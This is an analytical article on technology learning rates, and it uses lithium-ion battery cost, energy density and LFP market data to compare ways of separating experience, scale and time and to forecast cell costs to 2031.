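The most direct correction is to fit the learning rate to costs rather than prices. Reichelstein and Sahoo's method requires regular accounts, along with records of shipments, inventories and factory capacity, from companies that make little besides the product being studied. They left out the American manufacturer SunPower because its large business developing solar projects obscured its manufacturing costs. The analyst also has to spread the price of equipment over its working life. Henderson warns that accounts can be misleading, because a company that records a purchase as an immediate expense appears to have a different cost trend from one that records it as an investment.

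Without company accounts, an analyst can estimate costs by subtracting estimated margins from prices, as Barwick and colleagues did for car batteries. This requires detailed data on sales and prices, and a model of how buyers and sellers behave. If the model assumes that companies always charge the most profitable price, its estimates may be wrong during a glut in which they are selling at a loss.

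Input prices are easier to find. An analyst can add the price of the main material to the regression, as *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) does. This works only if the data include years when the material price and cumulative production moved differently. The price should be per kilogram, because material cost per watt also falls when manufacturers learn to use less material, and controlling for it would remove that improvement from the estimated learning rate.

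Another approach is to model the effect of a shortage separately. In *A model for global and Australian electricity generation technology learning*, Hayward and Graham (2009) left the 2000s rise in wind turbine prices out of their experience curve. They instead added a premium that buyers pay when investment in a technology is large relative to the whole market for power plants. Without this premium, their model installed wind power in unrealistically large bursts. This approach requires an estimate of how strongly prices respond to shortages. It also requires treating the price rise and the later fall the same way, because leaving out only the rise would make the learning rate too high.

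An analyst who has only price data can choose a period that covers a whole cycle, so that margins are about the same at both ends. For Brazilian ethanol, the learning rate over the whole cycle was 20%, compared with 53% during the shakeout. Using a whole cycle also reduces the sensitivity to the choice of years described earlier, but it is only possible once the cycle has finished. The price of storage batteries fell by 45% in 2025 and rose by 23% in 2026, leaving it 32% lower than in 2024, a decline of about 18% a year. How close that is to the decline in cost depends on how similar makers' margins and material prices were in 2024 and 2026.

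## Is energy density a better measure of technical progress than cost?

Energy density is a better measure than cost of progress in battery cell design, because larger factories and price wars don't increase the energy a cell stores per litre. It is a poor guide for buyers who have plenty of room and just want cheap storage. Lithium-ion cells have improved two to three times as fast on price as on energy stored per kilogram. But price alone leaves out the value of a smaller, lighter battery. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as part of what a cell provides, their learning rate rose from 20% to 27%.

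### Why scale affects energy density less

Storage battery prices fell 45% in 2025 and rose again in 2026, but the cells inside did not become much better and then worse. A maker's margin, the price of lithium and a tariff all change what a battery costs, but not how much energy it stores per litre. Making the same cell in a larger plant does not change its energy density either. Energy density also needs no correction for inflation or exchange rates.

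Physical properties also determine which uses are possible. *X-Change*, a report by Walter, Bond and colleagues (2023) for the energy research organisation RMI, estimates that long-haul electric trucks become economically attractive at a specific energy of about 400 Wh/kg, and that short electric flights become feasible at 500 to 650 Wh/kg. Below that range, a cheaper battery would still be too heavy for the flight.

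### The two rates in the same units

Walter and colleagues report that the cost of cells falls by 19% to 29% with each doubling of cumulative production, while the energy density of the leading cells rises by 7% to 18%. They measure energy per kilogram, so the 7% to 18% range describes specific energy.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, because one describes a fall and the other a rise. If cost falls by 50%, the energy that a dollar buys rises by 100%. The table converts cost into energy per dollar.

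| Measure | Period | Change per doubling, as reported | Gain in energy per dollar or per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell price | 1991–2023 | −19% | +23% |
| Cell price | 2003–2023 | −29% | +41% |
| Specific energy of leading cells | 1993–2023 | +7% | +7% |
| Specific energy of leading cells | 2012–2023 | +18% | +18% |

On a logarithmic scale, price improved about three times as fast as specific energy over the long periods and about twice as fast over the short ones. The second comparison is rougher because the short periods start nine years apart.

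Newer prices show how unstable the learning rate for cost is. Walter and colleagues report an average cell price of $107 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. BloombergNEF's survey of December 2025 found $74, which is 31% less. Annual demand for batteries had been doubling every two years since 2014. If cumulative production kept up that pace, it doubled once between 2023 and 2025, and the learning rate was about 31%. Pack prices then rose 5% in 2026. If cell prices did the same, the learning rate for 2023 to 2026 was only about 19%. One more year of data therefore moves the estimate from just above the top of Walter and colleagues' range to the bottom of it, and nothing about the cells themselves explains the difference.

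Expressing gains in specific energy per doubling of production brings back some of this instability, because the rate then depends on how fast production grows, as it does with cost. If specific energy rises 4.8% a year regardless of production, the gain per doubling is 10% when production doubles every two years and 21% when it doubles every four.

An annual rate avoids the problem. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) compared how well time trends and experience curves describe performance data. They conclude that Moore's law describes long-term change better when the data come from many different designs. Experience curves may be more relevant to a single design in one factory. Records of the best battery cells cover many designs, since they span many makers and several chemistries.

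### Counting energy density as part of the product

Ziegler and Trancik argue that price per kilowatt-hour understates progress in batteries because it doesn't account for a battery's size or weight. A cheap but much bulkier battery would not replace lithium-ion cells in most phones.

They therefore define the service that a cell provides as a product of its qualities:

service per cell = (energy capacity)^h₁ × (energy density)^h₂

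The weights h₁ and h₂ express how much each quality matters to buyers. Dividing the price of the cell by its service gives the price per service. With both weights set to one, this simplifies to

price per service = (price per kWh) / (energy density)

In the first section's example, a new chemistry lowered the price of a cell from $250 to $200 per kilowatt-hour by fitting more energy into the same space. Energy density rose from 0.6 to 0.75 kWh per litre, so the price per service fell by 36%, from about 417 (250/0.6) to about 267 (200/0.75), compared with a 20% fall in the price per kilowatt-hour.

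Price per service falls further than price per kilowatt-hour because energy density enters the formula twice. A denser cell of the same size stores more energy, which lowers its price per kilowatt-hour, and each kilowatt-hour also takes up less room. Counting both effects can be justified, since a buyer may value both. But giving energy density a weight of one implies that buyers would pay twice as much for a battery that stores the same energy in half the space, which is plausible for a phone but not for a power station.

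Ziegler and Trancik applied the formula using a record of energy density built from a database of 1,716 cells. For each year, they took the 98th percentile, the level that only about 2% of cells exceeded. Energy density rose from about 200 Wh/L in 1991 to over 700 Wh/L in 2018, while specific energy rose from about 80 to over 250 Wh/kg. Including energy density raised every rate of improvement for 1992 to 2016.

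| Cells | Annual decline, price per kWh | Annual decline, price per service | Learning rate, price per kWh | Learning rate, price per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 13.1% | 17.1% | 20.4% | 26.6% |
| Cylindrical | 13.3% | 17.4% | 24.0% | 30.9% |

Using specific energy in place of energy density gave slightly smaller increases.

These rates also reveal how fast energy density itself grew. In a regression on logarithms, the slope for price per service is exactly the slope for price minus the slope for energy density. For all cells, the implied gain is

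(1 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.171) − 1 = 0.048

or 4.8% a year. The same calculation with the learning rates gives about 8% per doubling of the number of cells produced.

Ziegler and Trancik chose weights of one because, without detailed surveys of buyers, any other values would have been arbitrary. The effect of other weights can be calculated from the implied gain in energy density of 4.8% a year. With a weight of h on energy density and one on capacity, the annual decline is 1 − 0.869/1.048^h.

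| Weight on energy density | Annual decline in price per service | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 32.3% |

The direction of the adjustment is clear for any buyer who cares about size. Its amount depends on how much importance the buyer gives to size, which nobody has measured and which probably differs between a laptop maker and an electricity company.

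### Correcting for scale and quality together

A fall in cost can overstate technical progress because it includes savings from larger factories, and understate it because it leaves out improvements in the product. The table gives a rough comparison of the two errors for lithium-ion cells. The engineering study of small cylindrical cells attributed nearly 30% of their fall in cost to economies of scale, so the table takes 30% off the logarithmic decline in price for all cells and then adds the gain in energy density with a weight of one.

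| Measure | Annual decline | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price per kWh | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| Scale removed | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| Energy density added | 17.1% | 26.6% |
| Scale removed and energy density added | 13.5% | 21.4% |

The two corrections almost cancel, so the uncorrected learning rate is close to the corrected one. This is partly luck, and the estimate for scale is rough and covers only one type of cell. With a weight of 0.5 on energy density, the corrected learning rate would be about 18%. For a buyer who does not care about size, it would be 14.8%, and the uncorrected rate would be too high.

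A surge in demand would upset the balance, because larger factories would increase the first error while cell design would not necessarily improve any faster.

### The best cells and the cells people buy

The price series in these calculations is a market average, while the density series tracks the 98th percentile of cells. Ziegler and Trancik considered using average energy density but lacked the market-share data to calculate it. They also found that cells had become more varied over time, with many well below the best available. If average energy density grew more slowly than the 98th percentile, the adjusted rates are too high.

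Another weakness of records for the best cells is that one product can move them. Ziegler and Trancik's series for specific energy ends at just over 250 Wh/kg in 2018. Walter and colleagues used other data after that and forecast 600 to 800 Wh/kg by 2030. Dividing out their assumed growth gives a starting point of roughly 500 Wh/kg in 2023, which matches a cell that the Chinese maker CATL had just unveiled and planned to use in aircraft. Specific energy had taken 27 years to triple, and on this record it then doubled in five. That one cell probably accounts for much of the recent rate of 18% per doubling.

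Most buyers have moved toward batteries with lower energy density. LFP cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt, are cheaper than nickel-based cells and tolerate more frequent charging, but they store less energy per kilogram. According to Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*, LFP cells made up over half of electric-vehicle batteries and more than 90% of storage batteries worldwide. Batteries International reports that their share of grid storage was well below 50% five years earlier.

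A shift from nickel-based to LFP cells can lower average specific energy even if both types improve. Suppose that nickel-based cells store 270 Wh/kg and LFP cells 180 Wh/kg, and that both figures rise by 10% while LFP's share of the energy capacity sold grows from 20% to 60%. Suppose also that costs stay at $100 per kilowatt-hour for nickel-based cells and $60 for LFP cells.

| | Before | After |
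|---|---|---|
| LFP share of capacity sold | 20% | 60% |
| Nickel-based cells, Wh/kg | 270 | 297 |
| LFP cells, Wh/kg | 180 | 198 |
| Average specific energy, Wh/kg | 245 | 228 |
| Average price per kWh | $92 | $76 |

Both chemistries have improved and neither has become cheaper, yet average specific energy falls by 7% and the average price by 17%. Looking only at specific energy, an analyst would conclude that progress had reversed. Price alone would lead them to credit manufacturers with savings that came from a change in what people bought. Analysts can avoid both mistakes by following each chemistry separately.

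The price gap in the example is realistic. The IEA reports that LFP packs were on average more than 40% cheaper per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based ones in 2025, though it attributes part of the gap to the lower energy density that stationary storage requires. The gap widened during the year, as LFP prices fell by more than 15% and those of nickel-rich batteries by less than 5%, according to Energy Digital's *IEA*. Some of the price advantage may not last, because many producers of LFP cathode material are selling at a loss, according to the IEA.

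Ziegler and Trancik's formula helps explain why buyers differ. If an LFP cell costs 40% less per kilowatt-hour than a nickel-based cell but stores a third less energy per litre, it is 40% cheaper for a buyer who gives energy density no weight. With a weight of one, its price per service is 0.6/0.667, or 90% of the nickel-based cell's, so it is 10% cheaper. With a weight of two, it is 35% more expensive.

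Ziegler and Trancik predicted in 2020 that batteries for stationary storage might get cheaper faster, because designers could ignore volume and weight. The spread of LFP and the fall in storage prices to 2025 fit this prediction. But the evidence is weak, because overcapacity and loss-making suppliers also lowered those prices, and the 2026 shortage raised them again.

### What makes energy density rise

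A larger factory does not directly raise energy density, but a larger market can raise it by funding research. Walter and colleagues say that research budgets grew along with battery sales. Patent filings rose by 15% a year over a decade, and inventors filed more than twice as many in 2018 as in 2011. If demand surged for several years, energy density might well improve faster, after a delay for research. The trend in energy density is therefore less affected by scale than cost is, but it does not show what would have happened without growth in demand.

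Manufacturing experience also contributes to energy density. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the charge capacity of the cathode in a standard cylindrical cell rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Makers fitted about 40% more cathode material into the same can, and each gram held nearly 30% more charge. Cells also used 95% of this capacity, up from 84%. New materials explain much of the gain, but better electrode pressing and tighter quality control probably helped, and companies can learn both on the production line.

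Higher energy density also lowers cost, so the two measures are not independent signs of progress. Ziegler and colleagues attribute about 48% of the fall in the cost of these cells to changes that also raised their usable energy density.

Chemistry limits how long any one source of improvement can last. The graphite in most anodes holds at most one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms. One mole of lithium carries 26.8 ampere-hours of charge, and six moles of carbon weigh about 72 grams, so the limit is 26.8/72, or 0.372 ampere-hours per gram. Ziegler and colleagues put the typical anode material at 0.334 in the late 1990s and 0.361 in the early 2010s, which is 97% of the limit. Further large gains require a different material, such as silicon. A forecaster who extends a trend of 4.8% a year assumes that researchers will keep finding such replacements in time.

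*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies that improved quickly without any commercial production. An experience curve cannot describe such a technology, because there is no cumulative production to double. Funk writes in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements. Funk and Magee selected only cases of rapid improvement, so their study shows that research can improve a technology without production but not how often it does. The prospect of later sales may also have motivated some of the research.

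### Physical measures of other technologies

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) compared physical measures with cost over more than a century. They recorded the best value any technology had reached for a given function, such as storing energy, and fitted a constant annual rate of improvement.

| Function | Physical measure | Annual gain | Annual gain per dollar |
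|---|---|---|---|
| Storing energy | Energy per kilogram | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Storing energy | Energy per litre | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Transmitting power | Power × distance | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| Computing | Calculations per second | 36.8% | 30.9% |

The choice of measure makes little difference when technologies improve at very different rates. Computing, for example, improved roughly ten times as fast as energy storage in both physical performance and performance per dollar.

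Over Koh and Magee's long record, energy storage improved at about the same pace on cost as on weight and volume, whereas the price of lithium-ion cells improved about three times as fast as their energy density. The main reason for the difference is probably that Koh and Magee's series follow whichever technology leads. By 2005, lithium batteries led on energy per kilogram, but no battery had beaten lead-acid on energy per dollar, so the rapid fall in lithium-ion prices did not yet appear in the cost series.

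The same method makes physical progress look smooth, because a new chemistry takes over as improvement in the old one slows. Koh and Magee found steady exponential improvement in energy per kilogram since 1884, with no sign of levelling off, but Walter and colleagues say energy density stagnated for more than half a century until the 1970s and 1980s. A forecast for the next ten years depends on which account is right, since a constant average rate over a century could include decades with little progress.

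A technology can improve quickly and still perform poorly. The energy capacitors store per litre rose by 21.5% a year, far faster than for batteries, but in 2005 the best capacitors still stored only about a hundredth as much energy per litre as the best batteries.

A physical measure can also include scale. In power transmission, power multiplied by distance describes the capacity of a whole line, so building longer and more powerful lines raises it. Koh and Magee explain that performance per dollar rose by only 4.3% a year because these larger lines also cost much more. Energy density avoids including scale because it divides by volume. For other technologies, an analyst needs a similar ratio, such as the efficiency of a solar panel rather than its total output.

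Cost can miss improvements in a technology, as Ziegler and Trancik describe, and engines are an example. The engine power that a dollar buys hardly changed in the 60 years before Koh and Magee's study. Koh and Magee suggest that makers had to spend money on fuel efficiency, quieter running and lower emissions, which watts per dollar doesn't measure. Ziegler and Trancik's example is Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A, when the company stopped focusing on making cars cheaper and began making them safer and more comfortable. Neither price per car nor price per pound of car reflected these improvements.

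Lifespan may matter most for batteries that store power for the grid. Some researchers multiply a cell's capacity by the number of times it can charge and discharge, which gives the total energy it can deliver over its life. A battery that costs $80 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 2,000 cycles costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered, before losses and fading capacity. If it lasts 4,000 cycles, it costs 2 cents. Neither price per kilowatt-hour of capacity nor energy density would reflect this improvement. Ziegler and Trancik could not include lifespan in their measure because comparable historical records of how cells lose capacity are scarce.

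## How should a cost forecast allow for the effects of scale?

A forecaster who only wants to know what batteries will cost in 2031 often doesn't need to separate the effects of scale from the learning rate. If output, factory size and time keep moving together as before, the measured rate includes their combined effect, and removing any part of it would make the forecast worse. The measured rate becomes unreliable when growth changes, when factories or turbines approach their largest practical size, or when the forecaster wants to know how extra production would affect cost.

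### Choosing a rate for the question

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| What will a unit cost in a given year if growth continues as before? | Measured learning rate, or annual rate of decline |
| What will it cost if growth speeds up or slows down? | Separate effects of experience, scale and time |
| How much would a subsidy lower the whole industry's cost? | Partial learning rate, plus learning shared between companies and any savings from larger factories |
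| How much would one company save by producing more? | The partial learning rate for a company's own experience, plus savings from its own larger factories |

The difference between savings from scale and savings from experience matters most when someone is choosing between technologies. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) models a cautious investor who divides money between two technologies that both follow experience curves. Investing in a technology makes it cheaper, which favours putting most of the money into one, but uncertainty favours spreading it. In some cases two very different portfolios are almost equally good, and a small change in a parameter such as a learning rate switches the best choice from one to the other. An analyst who mistakes savings from scale for savings from experience could therefore choose the wrong technology, even if the price forecasts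 for both looked reasonable.

### Splitting cost into parts

The first step is to divide the price into materials, manufacturing and margin, because each changes for different reasons. *From minerals to dollars* (Pechancová, Hrbáčková and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 models of lithium-ion battery cost and puts raw materials at 50% to 70% of the total. Way, Lafond and colleagues note that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have experience exponents near zero, so experience does little to make the minerals themselves cheaper. The cost of materials per kilowatt-hour falls mainly when makers use less of them, process them more cheaply or switch to a cheaper chemistry.

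Margins follow supply and demand, so the forecaster should estimate them over a full cycle of shortage and glut. Reichelstein and Sahoo did this for solar modules by extending the trend in estimated cost instead of the trend in prices. If a glut has pushed a battery maker's price 10% below its normal level, a forecast that starts from that price will make every later price 10% too low.

The parts may also need different measures of experience. *The structure of technological learning* lists two uncertainties a forecaster has to settle for a new technology: whether learning is global or local, and whether variants of the technology share it. Companies trade battery cells worldwide, so world production is a sensible measure for cells. Installing a grid battery involves local builders and permits, so national experience may matter more for installation.

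Some forecasters set a floor price based on the cost of materials. Such a floor holds only for the battery chemistry it was calculated for. In 2024 the average battery for a passenger electric car cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour for the first time, after a 27% drop in one year. Canary Media attributes the drop partly to a collapse in metal prices and partly to the spread of nickel-free LFP cells. A floor calculated from the usual prices of nickel and cobalt could have been higher than the actual 2024 price.

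### Limiting the savings from scale

Where the data allow, the forecaster should estimate the effects of experience, scale and time separately, then consider how much longer scale can keep growing. For example, Pratama and colleagues forecast the cost of onshore wind to 2050, assuming that capacity grows eightfold, or three doublings. In their model, the average turbine grows only from 3.0 to 4.2 megawatts, and the cost falls by 15%, from $1,425 to $1,213 per kilowatt. Their ordinary learning rate of 8.9% would give a fall of 24%, to about $1,080. That rate comes from a period in which turbines became about 100 times as large, so a forecaster who uses it assumes that turbines will keep growing in the same way.

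The opposite error can occur with a new technology. Its first plants are small because their builders are still testing it. Pratama and colleagues argue that an experience curve fitted to these small plants will underestimate how quickly cost falls once builders move to full-sized ones.

The limit on unit size should depend on experience as well as the date. If turbines in a cost-minimizing energy model double in size by 2040 regardless of how many are built, the model will tend to postpone construction until then. But makers could not develop the larger turbines without building smaller ones first. Pratama and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the maximum size grow only as makers build more units.

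### Three doublings of battery production

Lithium-ion cells cost an average of $74 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news. EcoPolitic's *The global battery market grew by 20%* reports that the use of lithium-ion batteries rose sixfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 43% a year. If cumulative production grows at about that pace, it will double roughly every two years, or three times by 2031.

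Our World in Data's learning rate of 18.9% gives a cost of 74 × 0.811³, or about $39, a fall of 47%. The partial learning rate of 9.2% from Barwick and colleagues gives 74 × 0.908³, or about $55, a fall of 25%. IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026) reports an updated estimate close to Our World in Data's, at 19% per doubling since 1998, with prices up to 2024.

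The 9.2% rate leaves out other causes of the past decline, including industry-wide progress and larger plants. A forecast that uses this rate alone assumes that those causes will all stop in 2025, so it would underpredict the decline even if 9.2% were exactly right. That makes it a mistake to treat $55 as the forecast corrected for scale.

The forecast also has to add back the other causes of falling costs, but not always in the form in which they were estimated. Barwick and colleagues estimated in January 2025 a time trend of $32 per kilowatt-hour a year, which was plausible when batteries cost several hundred dollars per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting $32 a year from $74 would bring the cost of cells to zero in less than two and a half years, so the forecast needs a percentage trend instead.

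The following split is consistent with the measured rate of 18.9% when production doubles every two years:

| Cause | Reduction in cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 9.2% per doubling of cumulative production | Barwick and colleagues |
| Scale | 4.5% per doubling of annual output | The engineering estimate for larger cell plants, assuming that plants grow as fast as output |
| Time | 3.3% a year | Whatever is left |

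Over two years these factors multiply to 0.908 × 0.955 × 0.967², or 0.811. The split is rough because Barwick and colleagues counted experience in cars instead of kilowatt-hours and applied their rate to part of the cost, and because the figure for time is a remainder that nobody has estimated directly.

### Slower and faster growth

The scenarios use the formula

cost = 74 × 0.908^n × 0.955^k × 0.967^t

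where n is the number of doublings of cumulative production, k is the number of doublings of annual output and t is the number of years. They assume that output grew steadily at 41% a year until 2025, which makes cumulative production about 2.9 times annual output at the start. Annual output then grows at 10%, 41% or 60% a year. Costs are for 2031, in dollars per kilowatt-hour.

| | Output grows 10% a year | 41% a year | 60% a year |
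|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of cumulative production | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Doublings of annual output | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Cost with an annual decline of 9.9% | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Cost with a learning rate of 18.9% | 49 | 39 | 34 |
| Cost with a learning rate of 9.2% alone | 61 | 55 | 52 |
| Cost with experience, scale and time | 48 | 39 | 35 |
| Same, but plants stop growing in 2025 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
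| Same, but the time trend is really shared learning | 52 | 39 | 34 |

The simple 18.9% curve comes within about a dollar of the three-part formula in every scenario because two errors nearly cancel, even though more than half of its rate comes from sources other than a company's own experience. When growth slows, the curve overstates the savings from scale, because output grows by less than cumulative production. It also understates other progress, which continues even when cumulative production takes longer to double. In the fast scenario, the curve understates the savings from scale and overstates other progress.

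The curve forecasts cost much less accurately if plants reach their largest useful size. In the fast scenario, it gives $34, while the three-part formula gives $43 with no further savings from scale. A forecaster with little data may therefore learn more from asking how large battery plants can get than from refining the learning rate.

The choice of model matters far more when estimating the effect of a policy. Four of the methods give the same $39 at 41% growth, but they disagree about how much cheaper cells would be in 2031 if output grew 60% a year instead of 10%. The annual trend implies no difference, the three-part formula 27%, the 18.9% curve 30%, and the version with shared learning 35%. Past prices alone could hardly distinguish between these answers, because all four methods describe the same past under steady growth.

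Comparing the annual and per-doubling rates is a useful check on any forecast, because the learning rate alone can wrongly suggest that progress has sped up. In the slow scenario, cumulative production takes about 11 years to double three times instead of six, and the three-part formula then gives a cost of $35. The measured learning rate would be 22%, higher than before, even though cost would be falling by only 6.3% a year.

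The same check shows why old annual rates can mislead. Ziegler and Trancik found that cell prices fell 13.1% a year between 1992 and 2016. With the learning rate of 18.9%, that implies cumulative production doubled about every year and a half. Production now doubles less often. Extending the 13.1% rate from $74 would give about $32 in 2031, but anyone who prefers that forecast has to explain why cost would keep falling as fast as before.

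### Allowing for the wrong model

The distributional method described earlier gives an error band for one model, which is too narrow if the model itself may be wrong. One way to widen it is to add the variance between models:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' forecasts

A typical yearly shock of 0.10 in the logarithm of cost is normal for a technology improving at about 10% a year. If battery costs have shocks of this size, the 95% range for 2031 is about $21 to $73, based on 33 past yearly changes and the usual allowance for persistent shocks. Giving equal weight to the 15 forecasts in the table, leaving out those that use 9.2% alone, produces a central value of about $42 and widens the range to $21 to $81.

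The extra width is modest because yearly shocks account for most of the uncertainty over six years. Disagreements between models contribute about a sixth of the variance over that period. They would contribute about a quarter over 15 years, because they grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, faster than the effect of shocks.

Forecast ranges from more elaborate methods can also be badly wrong. Pechancová and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting the cost of nickel-based cathode materials: random draws from past prices, ARIMA (a standard time-series model), and a neural network. Each method gave a range that should have contained 90% of later costs. In tests up to 66 days ahead, the ranges from random draws contained only 22% to 29% of later costs, and those from the neural network contained 0% to 32%. ARIMA's ranges contained 77% to 100%, and its central forecasts were also the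 most accurate.

Pechancová and colleagues still prefer random draws, because ARIMA's range widens until it is of little use. The range for one chemistry grew from 1.6 to more than 60 within a year, around a central forecast of about 55. A range that wide is hard to plan a purchase around, but a narrow range that usually misses the actual price is worse, because the buyer will prepare for the wrong prices. Pechancová and colleagues also excluded prices from 2021 and 2022 from the random draws as unusual. Battery prices rose in 2022 and again in 2026, so a forecast of what buyers will pay needs to allow for such years.

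### Energy density as a check

Energy density needs a separate forecast, based mainly on time, because its gains come largely from new designs and materials. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design.

The trend also needs a limit for each chemistry. Suppose a cell stores 700 watt-hours per litre and no practical cell of its type can exceed 900. At the historical growth rate of 4.8% a year, it would reach 927 in six years. A simple alternative is to assume that makers close a constant share of the remaining gap each year. The first year's gain of 33.6 watt-hours per litre is 16.8% of the gap of 200. If that share stays constant, the cell reaches about 834 after six years, a gain of 19% instead of 32%. A new chemistry would have a different limit, and the forecaster should treat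 its arrival as a separate scenario.

This forecast can then be used to check whether $39 is plausible. If materials make up 60% of the 2025 price, they cost about $44 per kilowatt-hour, and manufacturing and margin make up the other $30 or so. The $39 forecast for the whole cell in 2031 is therefore below the current cost of its materials alone. Even if manufacturing and margin fell by half, to $15, the cost of materials would have to fall by 44%, to about $25.

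Higher energy density could provide part of that saving, because the same materials would store more energy. If the materials in each cell cost the same as before, a 32% gain in energy density would reduce the materials cost per kilowatt-hour to about $34, and a 19% gain would reduce it to about $37. Materials would still have to become 26% or 34% cheaper, respectively, in some other way. This is possible, especially if more buyers switch to cheaper chemistries, but the forecaster should investigate how likely it is. If it seems unlikely, the forecast should be closer to $50.

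The $39 already includes the saving from energy density, because the learning rate of 18.9% comes from prices per kilowatt-hour, which fell as cells stored more energy. Dividing $39 by 1.32, which gives about $30, would count that saving twice. The division does make sense for Ziegler and Trancik's price per service, but the result is then no longer a price per kilowatt-hour.

### Do models with more factors forecast better?

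The most serious objection to separating the causes is that forecasters rarely have enough data to do it. Pratama and colleagues say the data needed to separate the effects of research, regulation and factory size from those of learning may be hard to get and uneven in quality. They did not compare their model with other multi-factor models for the same reason.

The best direct comparison so far, by Nagy and colleagues, supports the objection. Adding a second predictor to Wright's law made their forecasts worse, especially at long horizons. They attribute this to the extra parameter, which lets a model fit chance variation in the data. Lafond and colleagues cite this result as a reason to estimate only one parameter from short records.

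Nordhaus's estimates for American business show how an extra factor can turn a small change in growth into a large forecast error. Adding a time trend raised the exponent on experience from 0.278 to 2.15. If growth in experience slowed by one percentage point, the forecast decline in cost would slow by about 0.3 points a year with the first exponent and by more than two points with the second.

Production in Nagy and colleagues' data mostly grew steadily, so these tests do not settle whether separating scale from experience would improve forecasts for a production surge. Nagy and colleagues also estimated every parameter separately for each technology, using only its own short record. A forecaster can instead take the effect of plant size from engineering studies, as the battery scenarios do, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. This should reduce the risk of overfitting, but it makes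 the forecast depend on whether the engineering estimate applies to the new case.

Other multi-factor models add research. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, estimates two equations for a range of electricity technologies. In the first, cost depends on cumulative research spending, R, and cumulative capacity, K:

log cost = constant − r × log R − b × log K

In the second equation, capacity depends on cost and time, because cheaper technologies attract more buyers. Jamasb finds that cost generally fell more per doubling of research spending than per doubling of capacity, and that curves based on capacity alone overstate learning by doing, especially for newer technologies.

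The results are a good reason not to attribute all cost reductions to production, but they are a weaker basis for forecasts. The time trend is in the capacity equation, not the cost equation, so exogenous progress could still inflate the estimated effects of research and capacity. Jamasb also dropped the time variable when its coefficient was insignificant or had the wrong sign, and used a simpler model for technologies where the full one gave implausible results. Choosing models this way makes the final estimates look more consistent than the data are. A forecaster using the cost equation also has to predict research spending.

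A higher learning rate for research does not necessarily make research the better investment. Each rate gives the cost reduction from one doubling, and doubling a small research budget may cost far less, or save far less in total, than doubling a large fleet of power plants. Jamasb finds that, for most of the technologies, research and capacity were poor substitutes for each other, so cutting one to pay for the other could slow progress.

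Greentech Media's *Study* describes a battery cost model by Daniel Kammen of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues that uses more than one factor. It predicted faster declines than earlier analyses. One-factor models overestimated lithium-ion costs between 2010 and 2015, but those years were the latest in the data that Kammen and colleagues used, so a better fit to them does not show how well the model forecasts. A fairer test would fit both kinds of model to data up to 2015, give both the actual production after that, and compare their forecasts with prices through the glut of 2025 and the shortage of 2026.
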